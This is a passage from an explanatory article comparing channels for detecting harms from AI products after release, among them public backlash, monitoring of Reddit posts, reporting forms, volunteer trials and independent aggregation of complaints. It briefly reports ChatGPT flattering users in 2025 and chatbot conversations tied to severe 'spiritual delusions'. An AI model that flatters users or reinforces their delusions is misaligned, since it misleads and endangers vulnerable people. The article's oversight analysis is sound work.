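| Who is heard | People whose posts attract attention | People who post on the chosen forum | Anyone affected, if the channel accepts non-users | Volunteers and a random sample of the public |
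| Resistance to organized campaigns | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate, if someone checks the reports | High for the survey |
| Harm before detection | Can reach everyone the feature affects | Continues until an alert and an investigation | Continues until enough people report it | Mostly limited to volunteers |
| Who controls the response | The company, under public pressure | The company, though outsiders can raise the alert | The company or an outside administrator | The company, which has made a public promise |

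Organized campaigns are a problem for any channel open to the public. A few hundred protesters could raise a theme's share of posts on Reddit or flood a reporting form. An administrator can limit this by counting people instead of messages and checking a random selection of reports. Campaigners can't add themselves to a random sample of people, though they can still influence what those people think.

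A volunteer trial gives the best protection on most of these measures, but it can miss harms that are rare or slow to develop. If one user in 10,000 has a mental health crisis after six months, a one-month trial with 3,000 people will almost certainly miss it. A developer would still need a reporting channel after release, and it should be open to people close to the user, since someone in a crisis may not see the chatbot as the cause.

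### Can a company bury the complaints?

Defenders of learning from backlash could object that a company can easily ignore complaints that only it can see. Women reported Grok's pictures of them to X and got no answer. X restricted the tool only after the matter became public and governments intervened. Dai and colleagues accept that a company running its own channel might ignore the results or keep them private.

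But public backlash does not expose every serious complaint. Dai and colleagues compare two problems with ChatGPT from the spring of 2025. The first was flattery, which was easy to show in a funny screenshot, and OpenAI reversed the update that caused it within days. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions", some of which had been developing for weeks. National publications covered these cases, but OpenAI took no comparably decisive action at the time. The delusions were also harder to fix, so the difference in publicity may explain only part of the difference in OpenAI's response.

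One solution is for outsiders to collect the complaints. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to gather reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the reports, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. FairFare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers, had more success. It helped drivers organize and led to legislation. But outside projects often struggle to find lasting funding, and they can't see a company's internal records.

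PuLSE is harder for a company to suppress because it uses public posts and outsiders can run it as long as Reddit lets them collect the data. The researchers already publish results and update them daily. But people won't post everything they might put in a private report, particularly about their health or a sexual picture of themselves.

A company that runs a reporting channel could send a copy of each report to an independent body, so that the company doesn't have sole control over what is made public. That body would publish monthly totals for each kind of problem, with personal details removed, and the company would have to respond publicly whenever a total passed a limit set in advance. People who filed reports would still be free to post about their experiences or talk to journalists. If a backlash followed, journalists could check whether a dozen people or several thousand had reported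 the same problem, and how long the company had known.
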